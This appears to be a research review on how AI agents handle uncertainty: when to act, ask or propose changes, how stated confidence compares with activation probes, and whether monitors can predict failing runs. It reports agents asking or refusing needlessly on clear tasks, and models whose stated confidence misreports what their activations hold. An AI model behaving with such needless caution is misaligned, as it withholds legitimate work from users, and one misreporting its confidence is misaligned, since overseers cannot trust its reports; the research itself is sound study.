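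It also isn't clear that separating the two kinds of uncertainty caused the gains. The prompt for the new method told the agent to "be meticulous" about missing details and gave it a firm rule for when to ask. The prompt for the single-number agent told it only to seek clarification if the goal was ambiguous. A fairer comparison would give both agents the same rule.

The 0.5 threshold isn't comparable across models. Raising it to 0.75 on the household tasks cut GPT-5.1's recall from 48% to 4% but improved DeepSeek's F1 from 0.72 to 0.88.

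Neither number measures the risk of side effects. "Delete accounts that nobody has used for six months" is a complete request, and deleting an idle account certainly advances the task, so both numbers could be right and the invoicing script could still break.

### Seeing a gap and knowing what to do about it

A missing detail does not always matter. Suppose a company asks an agent to delete "unused" accounts without saying whether that means six months without a login or a year. If all forty accounts the agent might delete have been idle for two years, both definitions give the same list and the agent can proceed. If some have been idle for only eight months, the definitions give different lists and the agent needs to ask. But if the company also wants to keep only 100 accounts and people have used 120 this month, clarifying "unused" will not resolve the conflict, so the agent should propose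 changing one of the requirements.

*Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem actionable indeterminacy. The agent should act if some action is acceptable under every possible meaning of the request. If each meaning allows some action but no action is acceptable under all of them, the agent should ask the question that decides between the meanings. If the constraints leave no acceptable action, it should propose the smallest permitted change to them.

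The researchers turned these rules into 4,320 puzzles about allocating objects, scheduling meetings, choosing apartments and matching people. In half of them, the right answer was to act. GPT-6 Astra chose the right kind of response 93% of the time, and 303 of its 321 mistakes came on puzzles where it should have acted. It erred on 14% of those puzzles and less than 1% of the rest, while Claude 5 Sonnet erred on 22% and 4%. Both models were good at spotting when they needed to ask or propose a change, but they often asked or proposed changes unnecessarily.

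The earlier models in the reservation study made the opposite mistake. Many could report that a second match existed but acted anyway. The different setups may explain some of the contrast. The puzzles involved no tools, and two of the four possible answers were to ask a question. The reservation agents had a tool for canceling and a system prompt that stated only their role.

GPT-6 Astra also did better when Li and colleagues spelled out what each kind of answer had to contain. On a separate set of 540 puzzle pairs, it got both decisions right 98% of the time with these instructions, compared with 77% with the original ones. Some needless questions may therefore come from unclear instructions about the answer rather than a poor grasp of the problem.

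### The cost of needless caution

Agents that work with tools also stop without good reason. In tests by Liu and colleagues, models failed about one in seven of the sound tasks that only asked for information, each time because the judge counted their response as declining or asking for clarification.

Some models are much more hesitant. In the reservation study, when the search listed a single match, Mistral Large 3 took the action in only 8% of runs, Gemini 3.8 Flash in 23% and Kimi K2.5 in 44%. The newest models acted in at least 96% of these runs, so general hesitancy doesn't explain why they refused to act when there were two matches. But after a note that other reservations might match, the newest models asked in most runs even when only one reservation matched. They couldn't have known there was only one, but the user still had to answer their question.

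Telling agents to be careful often makes them cautious even when the right action is clear. Zhao and colleagues added an instruction to act only within what the user's words authorize, and to ask if more than one record fits. When the search gave a total of two matches, the instruction cut the earlier models' rate of acting from 54% to 9%. Seven of the 36 models became properly selective, but 16 acted in at most a quarter of runs even when there was only one match.

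Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian propose leaving part of the decision to software that checks each tool call before it runs. The software blocks the call if required information is missing, if the agent can't confirm something the action depends on, or if the action has a large effect that the user hasn't explicitly approved. The company's policy defines which actions count as large, so the agent doesn't have to recognize the danger. In a preliminary evaluation with 144 scenarios and seven model families, these checks blocked 87.5% to 91% of hazardous actions, with usability of 75% to 92% on authorized tasks.

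Requiring somebody to approve every deletion would mean forty questions for the forty idle accounts. At $2 each, the questions would cost $80. If 2.2% of the accounts are in use, deleting the others saves about $196, so the rule is worth having. If each question cost more than $4.89, the company would do better to keep all the accounts.

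## Does stated confidence match what probes find inside the model?

An agent might state a 95% chance of success while its activations contain signs that the run will fail. If a probe can detect those signs, a company could rely on the probe instead of asking the agent. But a probe that predicts well isn't enough to establish that the agent "knows" more than it says.

### How to train and test a probe

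Suppose researchers want a probe that predicts whether a model's answers are right. They would do the following:

1. Let the model answer many questions, and mark each answer right (1) or wrong (0).
2. For each answer, record the activations at one layer of the network and one position in the text, such as the last token before the answer. This gives a list of several thousand numbers, h.
3. Find a list of weights w and a constant b that make the formula below give high probabilities for right answers and low ones for wrong answers.
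4. Repeat this for other layers and positions, and use a separate set of questions to choose the best.
5. Test the chosen probe on questions that played no part in steps 3 and 4.

*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the standard formula:

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

If w·h + b is 0, the probe gives 50%, and if it is 2, the probe gives 88%. This simple kind of probe consistently did better than the more complicated ones in the paper.

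Probe training usually minimizes the log loss, which is −log P for a right answer and −log(1 − P) for a wrong one. Like the Brier score, this loss is strictly proper, so a probe learns how often the model succeeds on the training questions as well as which activations go with success. Because the training aims for good calibration, a probe's calibration on similar questions is little evidence of what the model itself could report.

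Two controls help researchers interpret the result. A probe trained on randomly shuffled marks should score no better than guessing. A classifier that sees only the words of the question sometimes does as well as the probe, so researchers should also compare the two.

### What would count as a match?

A model's stated confidence could match a probe's estimates by ranking the answers in the same order, by giving similar values, or by changing for the same reasons. The example below compares a probe's estimates for four answers with the confidence that two invented models state.

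| Answer | Probe | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| 2 | 40% | 85% | 50% |
| 3 | 60% | 90% | 50% |
| 4 | 80% | 95% | 50% |

Model A's stated confidence ranks the answers exactly as the probe does, but it is 37.5 points higher on average. Model B's average matches the probe's, but its stated confidence doesn't rank the answers at all. As before, relabeling can correct A's numbers but not B's.

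A model's stated confidence and a probe's estimate could be identical and still have separate causes. For example, the probe might detect the topic of a question while the stated confidence depends on how fluent the answer looks. To find out whether they share a cause, researchers have to alter something, such as the evidence in the prompt or the model's activations, and see whether both estimates change.

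In the small models that Ghosh and colleagues tested, stated confidence hardly matched the probes' estimates, with a rank correlation of 0.086. The correlation rose to 0.83 after the researchers calibrated both signals separately for each combination of model and question set. However, most of that agreement reflects differences in difficulty between the combinations, which also inflate pooled AUROC.

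### A forecaster of news events

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing forecasts of distant consequences. The paper studies Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B trained to predict news events. In one question, the model had to predict which stadium would host the second leg of a tie between two football teams. The model usually received five news articles, reasoned in writing, and gave an answer with a probability. Its prompt stated that a version of the Brier score would determine its reward.

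The researchers trained probes at all 36 layers and at seven points in the text, from the start of the reasoning to its end. They also compared three ways of combining the activations of many tokens: a plain average, a weighted average with learned weights, and a measure of which activations tend to rise and fall together. They chose the third, at layer 21 and near the end of the reasoning. They seem to have based this choice partly on the test questions, which would make the probe look slightly better than it is.

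The test covered 3,020 forecasts, ten for each of 302 questions. The researchers then repeated it with two general-purpose models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air, without changing either model.

| Model | AUROC, probe | AUROC, stated | ECE, probe | ECE, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.044 | 0.093 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.054 | 0.287 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.102 | 0.255 |

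The forecaster's stated probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones as well as the probe did, but they were too high. Answers given a probability of 93% were right 70% of the time, and those given 75% were right 44% of the time. Below 50%, the stated probabilities were nearly calibrated.

The probe's advantage was smaller on other news sources. On questions from Sky Sports, its ECE was 0.064, compared with 0.089 for the stated probabilities. On questions from Al Jazeera, the figures were 0.140 and 0.178, and the stated probabilities ranked answers only a little better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.59. The probe's ECE was three times as large on Al Jazeera as on the original test, so a probe's calibration doesn't reliably carry over to new material either.

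### The probe had lessons that the model did not

Like the forecasts calculated from token probabilities, the probe had an unfair advantage over the stated numbers because it learned from thousands of marked answers. A fairer comparison could use the same answers to recalibrate the stated numbers, for example by replacing 93% with 70% and 75% with 44%.

For the forecaster, this would probably remove most of the difference in ECE, because the two rankings were equally good. Sarfati and colleagues call the model's overconfidence "less a failure of self-knowledge than of self-report". But the probe's main advantage was information about how often such forecasts come true, which could have come from the marks rather than from the model.

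A better ranking is stronger evidence, because recalibration with an increasing function leaves AUROC unchanged. The probe on GLM-4.5-Air ranked answers better than stated confidence did. In some attempts, the model had written a draft probability in its reasoning, which the probe could have detected. With those attempts removed, the probe's AUROC was still 0.11 higher (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.15). For GLM-4.7-Flash, removing attempts that leaked a draft answer cut the difference to 0.055, and the interval included zero.

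Sarfati and colleagues also ran a mathematics test that reduces the difference in training between the probe and stated confidence. They had a version of Qwen3-8B, trained with separate rewards for its answers and its stated confidence, attempt each of 145 competition problems four times. A probe on this model had an AUROC of 0.93. Stated confidence had at most 0.87, the score of the best alternative to the probe, which used token probabilities. After recalibration, however, stated confidence had a slightly lower ECE than the probe, at 0.125 compared with 0.143. Training the model to report its confidence therefore removed the probe's advantage in calibration, as measured by ECE, but not in ranking, as measured by AUROC.

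Comparing a probe with recalibrated stated confidence still favors the probe, because it can combine thousands of activation values in whatever way best predicts the outcome, while recalibration can only relabel one number. If the probe's ranking is better, that shows the activations contain useful information that the stated number lacks, but not that the model could have reported this information if asked properly.

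The information that probes find may also be more about the question than the answer. Probes that read the forecaster's activations at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, had an AUROC of about 0.76. All ten attempts at a question are identical at that point, so the probe must give them the same estimate. The news articles may explain much of this score, because the forecaster was right 86% to 94% of the time when the articles contained the answer and about 30% of the time when they didn't.

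Stated confidence also seems to depend mostly on the question. When Sarfati and colleagues made a larger version of the forecaster answer without reasoning, it stated almost the same confidence as it did with reasoning (a rank correlation of 0.90 across questions) and gave its usual answer 67% of the time. Reasoning raised its accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points.

### Changing the evidence

To audit the forecaster's reasoning, the researchers removed one news article at a time, 1,303 times in all, and compared the new forecasts with the old ones. The stated probability moved by more than five percentage points in 460 cases. In 107 of these (23%), the written reasoning changed no more than it normally did between attempts, so the article had apparently affected the forecast without any sign of this in the reasoning.

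The true share may be lower. Each forecast was an average of only three attempts, so some of the changes may have been due to chance. The researchers also measured changes in the reasoning by comparing words and characters, which could miss a short but important sentence.

They then did the reverse and inserted a false article, written by another model, into 489 questions. The forecaster changed its forecast and cited the article in 81% of the questions. It mentioned the article but resisted it in another 15%, and it changed its forecast without mentioning the article in only 2.5%.

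When the evidence changed, a probe's estimate moved in the same direction as the stated probability in 84% of cases, and in 79% of the 107 cases where the reasoning had stayed the same. Sarfati and colleagues therefore describe the probe as a lie detector for the written reasoning.

This description makes the stated probability sound less honest than it was. In all 107 cases the stated probability had moved, which is how the researchers found them, so anyone could have spotted the article's influence by comparing the two forecasts. The result is actually good news for stated confidence, since it suggests that the stated number and the probe respond to much of the same evidence. (Part of the agreement could be trivial, if the forecaster sometimes drafted its probability in the reasoning that the probe read.)

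### Changing the activations

Steering is a more direct test of what confidence does inside a model. Researchers average the activations from cases of high confidence, subtract the average from cases of low confidence, and add some multiple α of the difference while the model works:

steered activations = original activations + α × (high average − low average)

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) used this method to test whether confidence affects a model's decision to answer or abstain. They gave models factual questions with four possible answers, then repeated the questions with a fifth option to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 57% of the questions. It was equally likely to answer or abstain when its calibrated token probability for its original answer was about 77%.

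The researchers steered Gemma 3 27B, whose activations they could change, toward low and high confidence. The model abstained on 28% of questions without steering, 66.5% when steered toward low confidence, and 7.0% when steered toward high confidence. Its accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59% with low-confidence steering to 54% with high-confidence steering, presumably because it was answering questions it would otherwise have skipped.

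The activations clearly influence the decision, but what they represent is less certain. Kumaran and colleagues chose their high- and low-confidence cases by how much more probability the model gave to its best answer than to abstaining. The resulting direction already contained a preference for answering, so adding it predictably led to more answers. They also used only cases where the model was right, so the direction could not have captured the difference between right and wrong answers.

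The steering direction in the same experiment came from token probabilities, but the confidence the models stated in words helped predict whether they would later abstain, even after the researchers had accounted for token probabilities. This held for all four models, although stated confidence was worse than token probabilities at predicting whether an answer was right. In Gemma 3, a probe that read the activations just before the answer accounted for 39% of the variation in stated confidence and 58% of the variation in calibrated token probabilities.

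### Correct, or ready to commit?

If stated confidence predicts abstention better than it predicts correctness, it may not be an estimate of correctness. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested this with eight models. Each model answered a question and stated its confidence. Later, it was shown its answer again and chose whether to give that answer to a user or say "I don't know". The model had not been told about this choice when it stated its confidence.

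He calculated two AUROCs from the same stated numbers, one for predicting the later decision and one for predicting whether the answer was right. The AUROC for the decision was 0.16 higher on average, and recalibrating the stated numbers with an increasing function would not change that gap. For calibrated token probabilities, the two AUROCs did not reliably differ.

The difference alone doesn't prove much, however. Suppose a model honestly estimates its chance of being right and commits to every answer it rates above 70% and no others. Its estimates would predict its decisions perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but they would predict correctness imperfectly because some answers rated at 90% will be wrong.

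To separate these explanations, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for:

remainder = stated confidence − (a + b × token probability)

where a and b give the best-fitting line. For example, if answers with a token probability of 60% usually come with a stated confidence of 80%, and the model states 90%, the remainder is +10 points. If stated confidence were just a noisy estimate of correctness, the remainder should be noise and predict nothing.

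The table gives the median AUROCs for the four models that answered without reasoning, on two sets of questions.

| Signal | Predicts the later decision | Predicts correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, after removing token probability | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Token probability, after removing stated confidence | 0.63 | 0.69 |

The part of stated confidence that the best-fitting line did not explain still predicted whether the model would commit to its answer, but not whether the answer was right. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence mainly expresses readiness to commit. Recalibrating the stated numbers could affect this result, because a nonlinear adjustment would change both the line and what it leaves unexplained.

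Another possible explanation is that the model is sincerely wrong about its chance of being right, and this mistaken belief raises both its stated confidence and its willingness to commit. The remainder would then predict the decision but not correctness, as in the experiment. Readiness to commit and a poor estimate of correctness are hard to tell apart from behavior alone. The difference may not matter much to someone relying on the number, because in both cases the number is better evidence of what the model will do than of whether it is right.

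Removing token probabilities also works less well for models that reason at length, because their token probabilities carry less information about correctness by the time they answer. In four of seven tests with such models, stated confidence predicted correctness better than token probabilities did. Stated confidence still predicted the later decision better than it predicted correctness in 15 of 16 tests.

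The activations show the same pattern. In Gemma 4 31B, a probe that read the activations right after the answer predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94, but correctness with an AUROC of only 0.66. Some of this gap is expected because the same network makes the decision, while correctness depends on facts the network may not contain. Before the model answered, the AUROC for the decision was only 0.68, so most of the signal appeared after it had chosen an answer. Steering along a direction specific to stated confidence also changed how often the model abstained.

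### Circuits that inflate confidence

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of a network that produce high stated confidence. They worked mainly with two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Each model answered a factual question and then stated its confidence from 0 to 99. The researchers measured its tendency toward high numbers before it wrote one:

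confidence gap = average score of high numbers − average score of low numbers

The scores are the values the network converts into token probabilities. The high numbers ranged from 70 to 99, and the low numbers from 0 to 30.

They then replaced the model's confident wrong answers in the conversation with the true answers and asked for its confidence again. In many cases the gap fell sharply. They traced which connections in the network carried this change and found a small circuit, mostly in the middle and late layers. Removing 3,000 of more than 500,000 connections eliminated 74% to 79% of the gap. They found much the same parts with different question sets.

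In a control experiment, wrong answers lowered confidence about as much as true ones did. Qwen2.5 had answered, for example, that a man called Henry Feilden was an architect, when he was a politician. In cases like this, the researchers also replaced the model's answer with plausible wrong answers, such as "priest", and unrelated ones, such as "board game". The plausible answers lowered the gap by 7.7 on average and the unrelated ones by 8.7, compared with 8.5 for the true answers. This suggests that the circuit favors the answer the model itself gave, regardless of whether that answer is true. Zhao and colleagues write that the model is "confident in what it said, not in what is true", which fits Kumaran's findings about commitment.

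The researchers selected cases in which the true answer greatly lowered the model's stated confidence. In other cases the true answer raised it, and a largely different circuit was responsible. So the circuit that inflates confidence is only one part of how the model produces its stated confidence.

Weakening the circuit made the models much better calibrated. On one question set, steering lowered Llama's ECE from 0.57 to 0.02. But recalibrating the stated numbers with Platt scaling worked better. In four comparisons, Platt scaling fitted on half the answers lowered ECE on the other half to 0.01–0.04, while steering at its best strength lowered it to 0.02–0.10. Editing the circuit therefore provides useful evidence about where overconfidence comes from, but a company that only wants better-calibrated numbers doesn't need to edit the network.

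### Do accuracy and confidence have separate directions?

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, trained two probes on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. One predicts how often the model solves a problem, and the other predicts the confidence it states. Each probe's weights define a direction in the space of the model's activations. Miao and Ungar compared the two directions using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if the directions are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. In Qwen2.5-7B, the cosine was below 0.04 at every layer. They conclude that the model contains good information about its accuracy but does not use it when stating its confidence.

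A cosine near zero between two probes' directions is weak evidence that the probes measure different things. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two directions chosen at random are almost always nearly perpendicular. Perpendicular probes can also give similar estimates. Suppose two activations have a correlation of 0.9. If one probe uses only the first and another uses only the second, their directions have a cosine of 0, but their estimates have a correlation of 0.9.

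Miao and Ungar anticipated part of this objection and compared sets of directions instead of single ones. When they removed the ten directions that best predicted stated confidence, the accuracy probe kept 72% to 96% of its explanatory power. The strongest correlation between combinations of the two sets was 0.40. So accuracy and stated confidence seem weakly related in these models.

The angle also depends on the method and the prompt. When the researchers calculated the directions from differences between averages, the cosine reached +0.26 with a prompt that asked only for a confidence rating and fell as low as −0.63 with one that asked the model to rate its confidence and then solve the problem. They attribute this to interference from reasoning. But they describe taking the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, so the different instructions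 are a more likely cause.

Finally, the researchers used one probe to estimate the model's chance of solving each problem and steered its stated confidence toward that estimate. ECE fell from 0.35 to 0.03 for Mistral 7B and from 0.15 to 0.04 for Llama 3.1 8B. This shows that researchers can control the confidence a model states, but not that the model has learned to report its own estimate, because the target came from a probe trained on outcomes. A company with such a probe could read the probe's estimate directly.

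### The effect of wording

If a small change in the question changes the stated number, that number may not correspond to any single quantity inside the model. Ghosh and colleagues compared three formats and found that the resulting rankings barely agreed. Inside the network, the effect of wording is smaller but still considerable. Zhao and colleagues asked for confidence in three other ways, such as "How certain are you that it is correct?", and found that six to eight of the ten most important parts of the circuit stayed the same. But replacing the model's answer lowered the confidence gap by 10.6 with one wording and by 3.4 with another.

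A prompt's wording can also determine whether confidence affects a model's behavior. Kumaran and colleagues told models to abstain whenever their confidence fell below a given threshold. Gemma 3 rarely abstained at most thresholds when given the wording that worked for GPT-4o. The researchers tried 20 paraphrases and kept the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%.

Prompt wording can shape the internal direction that researchers call confidence. Miao and Ungar added notes to their prompts to get a wide range of confidence ratings, including one telling the model that it was "extremely uncertain" about its mathematical abilities. They then built the steering direction by comparing high and low ratings of the same problem. This cancels out the problem's difficulty, but the direction may mostly reflect how confident the prompt told the model to sound.

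### Information that the model may not use

A probe can find information that has no effect on the model's output. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), probes detected that a chain of calculations was working from corrupted input, but the models' stated confidence hardly reflected this. It worked more like a yes-or-no check on whether the final answer looked plausible. The paper suggests that the layers that produce the output may not use the error signal.

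An agent could have the same problem. Its activations might distinguish a login system with an invoicing script from one without, perhaps because it read a comment in the code twenty steps earlier. But that difference might not affect its stated confidence or its decision to delete the account. Researchers could test this by steering, which means changing the signal in the activations. If the agent's behavior stays the same, it probably wasn't using the signal, although the researchers may have changed the wrong direction.

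### From answers to actions

Nearly all of this evidence comes from models that answered a single question. None of them took actions through tools and then had to deal with the results. Even the news forecaster predicted events it could not influence, using articles it had not chosen. Games with hidden cards and strategies are closer to an agent's situation, and there too probes often found information missing from the models' answers.

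The findings about commitment may be the most relevant to agents. In Gemma 4, the signal that predicted the model's later decision was much stronger after the model had answered than before. If the same happens with actions, an agent that has chosen to delete an account may state high confidence partly because it has made that choice. It would then be better to ask how confident the agent is before it settles on an action, or to ask about several possible actions at once. Nobody seems to have tested this by comparing stated confidence with probe readings before and after an agent commits to something irreversible.

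A probe trained to predict whether runs pass their final check would not measure the risk to the invoices, and neither would other estimates fitted to past outcomes.

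## Can probes tell that a particular run is going to fail?

A probe might detect which attempts at a task will fail, or only that the task is hard. Either can produce a high pooled AUROC, so anyone who uses a probe to check an agent's stated confidence needs to know which it detects.

### Reading activations over a whole run

*Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* introduces two ways to predict success from the activations of coding agents. One, Latent Trajectory Dynamics, measures how far the activations move between observations, reasoning and actions. It reduces a run to 28 numbers, including

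path efficiency = distance from first to last activations / total distance traveled

If the activations travel 10 units in all but end 4 units from where they started, the path efficiency is 0.4. The other method, the Action Representation Probe, averages the activations from the end of every action in the run, compresses the average to 64 numbers and applies the usual logistic formula.

The researchers tested both methods on three small models, which had up to ten turns for each task. There were 200 Bash command-line tasks, 1,014 SQL database queries and 971 Python problems. The table gives the AUROC of both methods and of two alternatives that use only token probabilities. One is Holistic Trajectory Calibration, the 48-number method from Zhang and colleagues.

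| Model | Tasks | Average token probability | Holistic Trajectory Calibration | Latent Trajectory Dynamics | Action Representation Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | Bash | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | SQL | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | Python | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | Bash | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | SQL | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
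| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | Python | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | Bash | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | SQL | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | Python | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.78 |

One of the activation methods had the highest AUROC in all nine settings, beating Holistic Trajectory Calibration by 0.03 to 0.14. But the researchers never asked the agents how confident they were, so the results can't show whether the probes detected anything the agents wouldn't have reported.

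The agents also attempted each task only once, and always chose the most probable next token. A second attempt would therefore have gone almost the same way, so these scores may only reflect how hard the tasks were. (The researchers also don't seem to have kept questions about the same database together when they divided the SQL tasks for training and testing, so a probe could have learned which databases were hard.)

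The paper suggests running the probe before each command takes effect, so that a person could step in. However, it gives no AUROC for the first few actions, when a warning would be most useful.

### Comparing runs of the same task

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used collections of runs in which the same model had attempted the same task several times. The largest, from the SWE-agent project, has 80,036 coding runs by three Llama 3 models. Another, SWE-rebench, has 67,074 coding runs by Qwen3-Coder-480B, and a third has 6,834 runs by 17 models in ten domains. The researchers calculated both pooled and within-task AUROC.

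| Predictor | Runs | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate of the task | SWE-agent | 0.945 | 0.500 |
| Task description and name of the project | SWE-agent | 0.60 | 0.500 |
| Record of the first 5 turns | SWE-agent | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Record of the first 2 to 20 turns | SWE-rebench | 0.66–0.67 | 0.49–0.50 |
| EarlyEval, a published monitor, before the first action | SWE-rebench | up to 0.72 | 0.500 |
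| EarlyEval at the end of the run | SWE-rebench | up to 0.77 | below 0.58 |

The predictor in the first row, which the researchers call a difficulty oracle, uses no data from the run. It still has a higher pooled AUROC than any predictor in the table that uses such data.

The researchers needed models whose activations they could read, so they used runs that Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026), in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, had collected from two open-weight models, Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, with ten attempts at each of 500 software problems. The researchers trained linear probes at four layers, after 1, 3, 5 and 10 turns. Within-task AUROC averaged 0.513 for Laguna and 0.509 for Qwen. Only one configuration, at 0.551, was significantly better than guessing.

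Probes could read other information from the activations, including the length of the run and, almost perfectly, which software project the agent was working on. Length alone predicted failure with a higher pooled AUROC than the best Laguna probe at all four points, but its within-task AUROC was only 0.50, no better than chance.

Activations may still contain early signs of failure. The Laguna data can rule out a within-task AUROC above about 0.55, but not one of 0.53. The researchers also excluded Laguna runs longer than 16,000 tokens to save memory. The median run in the full collection had 36,000 tokens, so this result may apply only to unusually short runs.

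Their training may also have led the probes to miss signs that a particular run would fail. When most of the variation in success is between tasks, a probe can reduce its error most by learning which tasks are hard. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues trained a predictor only on differences between runs of the same task, using the agents' visible behavior. It reached 0.526 after one turn and 0.547 after five. They did not try this with activations.

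### How much could anyone know early on?

Before the first action, all attempts at a task have the same history, so even a perfect forecaster would have to give them the same chance of success. Its within-task AUROC would be exactly 0.5, and can rise above that only as the runs' real chances of success diverge.

Suppose that after five turns, half the attempts at a task have a chance p of succeeding and the other half have a chance 1 − p, with p above one half. A perfect forecaster ranks a success above a failure if the success came from the first group and the failure from the second, which has probability p². It ties if both came from the same group, which has probability 2p(1 − p). Its AUROC is therefore

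p² + ½ × 2p(1 − p) = p

If half the runs have a 60% chance of failing and the other half have a 40% chance, given their histories so far, the best possible AUROC is 0.60. Reading activations can't raise this limit, because the network computes them from the same histories. A low AUROC early in a run may therefore mean that the outcome is still open rather than that the probe is bad.

Runs become more predictable as they progress, at least for some models. Among SWE-agent runs that lasted at least ten turns, within-task AUROC rose from 0.51 after one turn to 0.60 after ten. On SWE-rebench, it stayed at chance through twenty turns. Li and colleagues found that agents searching the web often abandon one line of search for another, which may be one reason early signs can be weak. When they grouped tasks by how many of eight attempts succeeded, at least one switch occurred in 95% of runs on hard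 tasks and 64% on easy ones, and early uncertainty still predicted outcomes poorly within each group.

Stronger models' failures were harder to predict. In the collection with 17 models, within-task AUROC was 0.83 for the weakest model and 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest, and the correlation between ability and AUROC was −0.66. After ten turns on SWE-agent, AUROC was 0.64 for the smallest Llama and 0.57 for the largest. Weak agents may fail more obviously, such as by repeating a command that does not work, but the models differ in too many ways to establish the cause.

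A finished run can contain much clearer evidence of whether it failed. In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) converted every action and response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. They trained simple classifiers on about 33 labeled runs of a task and tested them on other runs of the same task. In customer service, function calling and medical diagnosis, the best classifiers reached AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.95. Differences in difficulty between tasks cannot explain these results, because every comparison was between runs of the same task.

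These classifiers have a large advantage, though, because after 33 attempts to handle the same customer's request, they can learn which actions lead to failure for that customer. Precog-RM, a model that Gill and colleagues trained across many tasks, needs fewer examples. With two successes and two failures, it did as well as the best separate classifiers with eight of each. Collecting labeled attempts is practical when a developer trains an agent on the same task many times, but a company that cleans up its login system once has none to compare with.

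### Failure in the first round

In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) make the best-known opposing claim, that probes can predict failure from the first round. They tested three small models (1.7 to 7 billion parameters) in the crafting game TextCraft and the simulated shop WebShop. In TextCraft, AUROC after the first round was 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.81 for Qwen3-1.7B. In WebShop, AUROC for Qwen3-1.7B rose from 0.59 in the first round to 0.90 by the third, while the probe on Llama-3.2-3B was near chance for the first two rounds.

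Ruan and colleagues trained and tested the probes on different tasks, so the probes could not memorize which tasks had failed. But they could still learn what hard tasks look like, such as a recipe with many ingredients. Ruan and colleagues reported only pooled AUROC. The probes did better than predictors based on visible behavior, such as error messages and token probabilities, but none of those predictors used the wording of the task, which the activations do reflect.

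Bulut examined a similar claim about mathematics, where a published probe seemed to predict success from the first four tokens of a model's reasoning. He used 128 problems that a 7-billion-parameter model had attempted 256 times each. A close reconstruction of the probe had a pooled AUROC of 0.85, but on the 22 problems with enough successes and failures to compare, its within-problem AUROC was 0.496 (95% confidence interval 0.466 to 0.527), which is about chance. It was no better at any of nine later points, up to 512 tokens.

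A predictor can get a high pooled score with very little information about how hard each problem is. Bulut predicted whether each of 192,315 DeepSeek-R1 solutions was correct from the model's success on its other attempts at the same problem. The AUROC was 0.87, even though 92% of the problems had only one other attempt.

Some attempts showed early signs of failure. When Bulut subtracted each problem's average activations before training the probe, within-problem AUROC was at chance after four tokens but reached 0.56 after 32. For three of the 22 problems, probes trained separately for each problem predicted failures from the first four tokens with an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.92. In two of these three, the failed attempts were much shorter than the successful ones because the model had answered without reasoning first. Such failures are easy to spot, but they were a small minority.

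The results of Ruan and colleagues therefore don't conflict with the others, because a pooled AUROC of 0.86 is compatible with a within-task AUROC of 0.50. This evidence doesn't establish their conclusion that a doomed run is visible from the first round. The conclusion may still be partly right for their agents, which were weak models on short tasks. More than a third of the runs ended within two rounds, so the first round was often a large part of the run. The rise from 0.59 to 0.90 in WebShop also suggests that the probe detected more as the run went on, although search results can reveal both how hard a shopping request is and how the attempt is going. Ruan and colleagues had four to eight runs of every task, so they could calculate within-task AUROC from their existing data.

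### When is it worth stopping a run?

Ruan and colleagues used their probes to stop runs during the first six rounds. They set the thresholds so that about 90% of the runs that would have succeeded could finish. In the best cases, this saved 60% of the generated tokens in TextCraft and 55% in WebShop. But a monitor can save this much without predicting anything about an individual run. If an agent always solves half of its tasks and always fails the other half, a monitor that identifies the tasks it always fails saves nearly half the tokens and loses no successes.

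The company could have saved those tokens by not starting the hopeless tasks. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared stopping runs with choosing tasks better. They simulated agents with a fixed budget by drawing from the recorded runs, and chose tasks using another model's success rates. With 2 million tokens, Qwen3.6 solved an average of 162 tasks when they were chosen this way and 53 when it took them in rotation. In a separate test, Laguna solved 0.6 to 4.2 fewer tasks, depending on the budget, when a monitor that could stop runs after five turns was added, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

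They then simulated monitors of different quality to find out when stopping a run would help. With a budget of 10 million tokens, the monitor needed a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 after five turns, and with 5 million it needed 0.93. If its mistakes fell mainly on harder tasks, it needed 0.90 to 1.00. In the example with two equal groups, an AUROC of 0.84 is possible only if half the runs already have an 84% chance of success and the other half 16%. On SWE-rebench, even a perfect monitor didn't help with a budget of 10 million tokens, but it did with 25 million.

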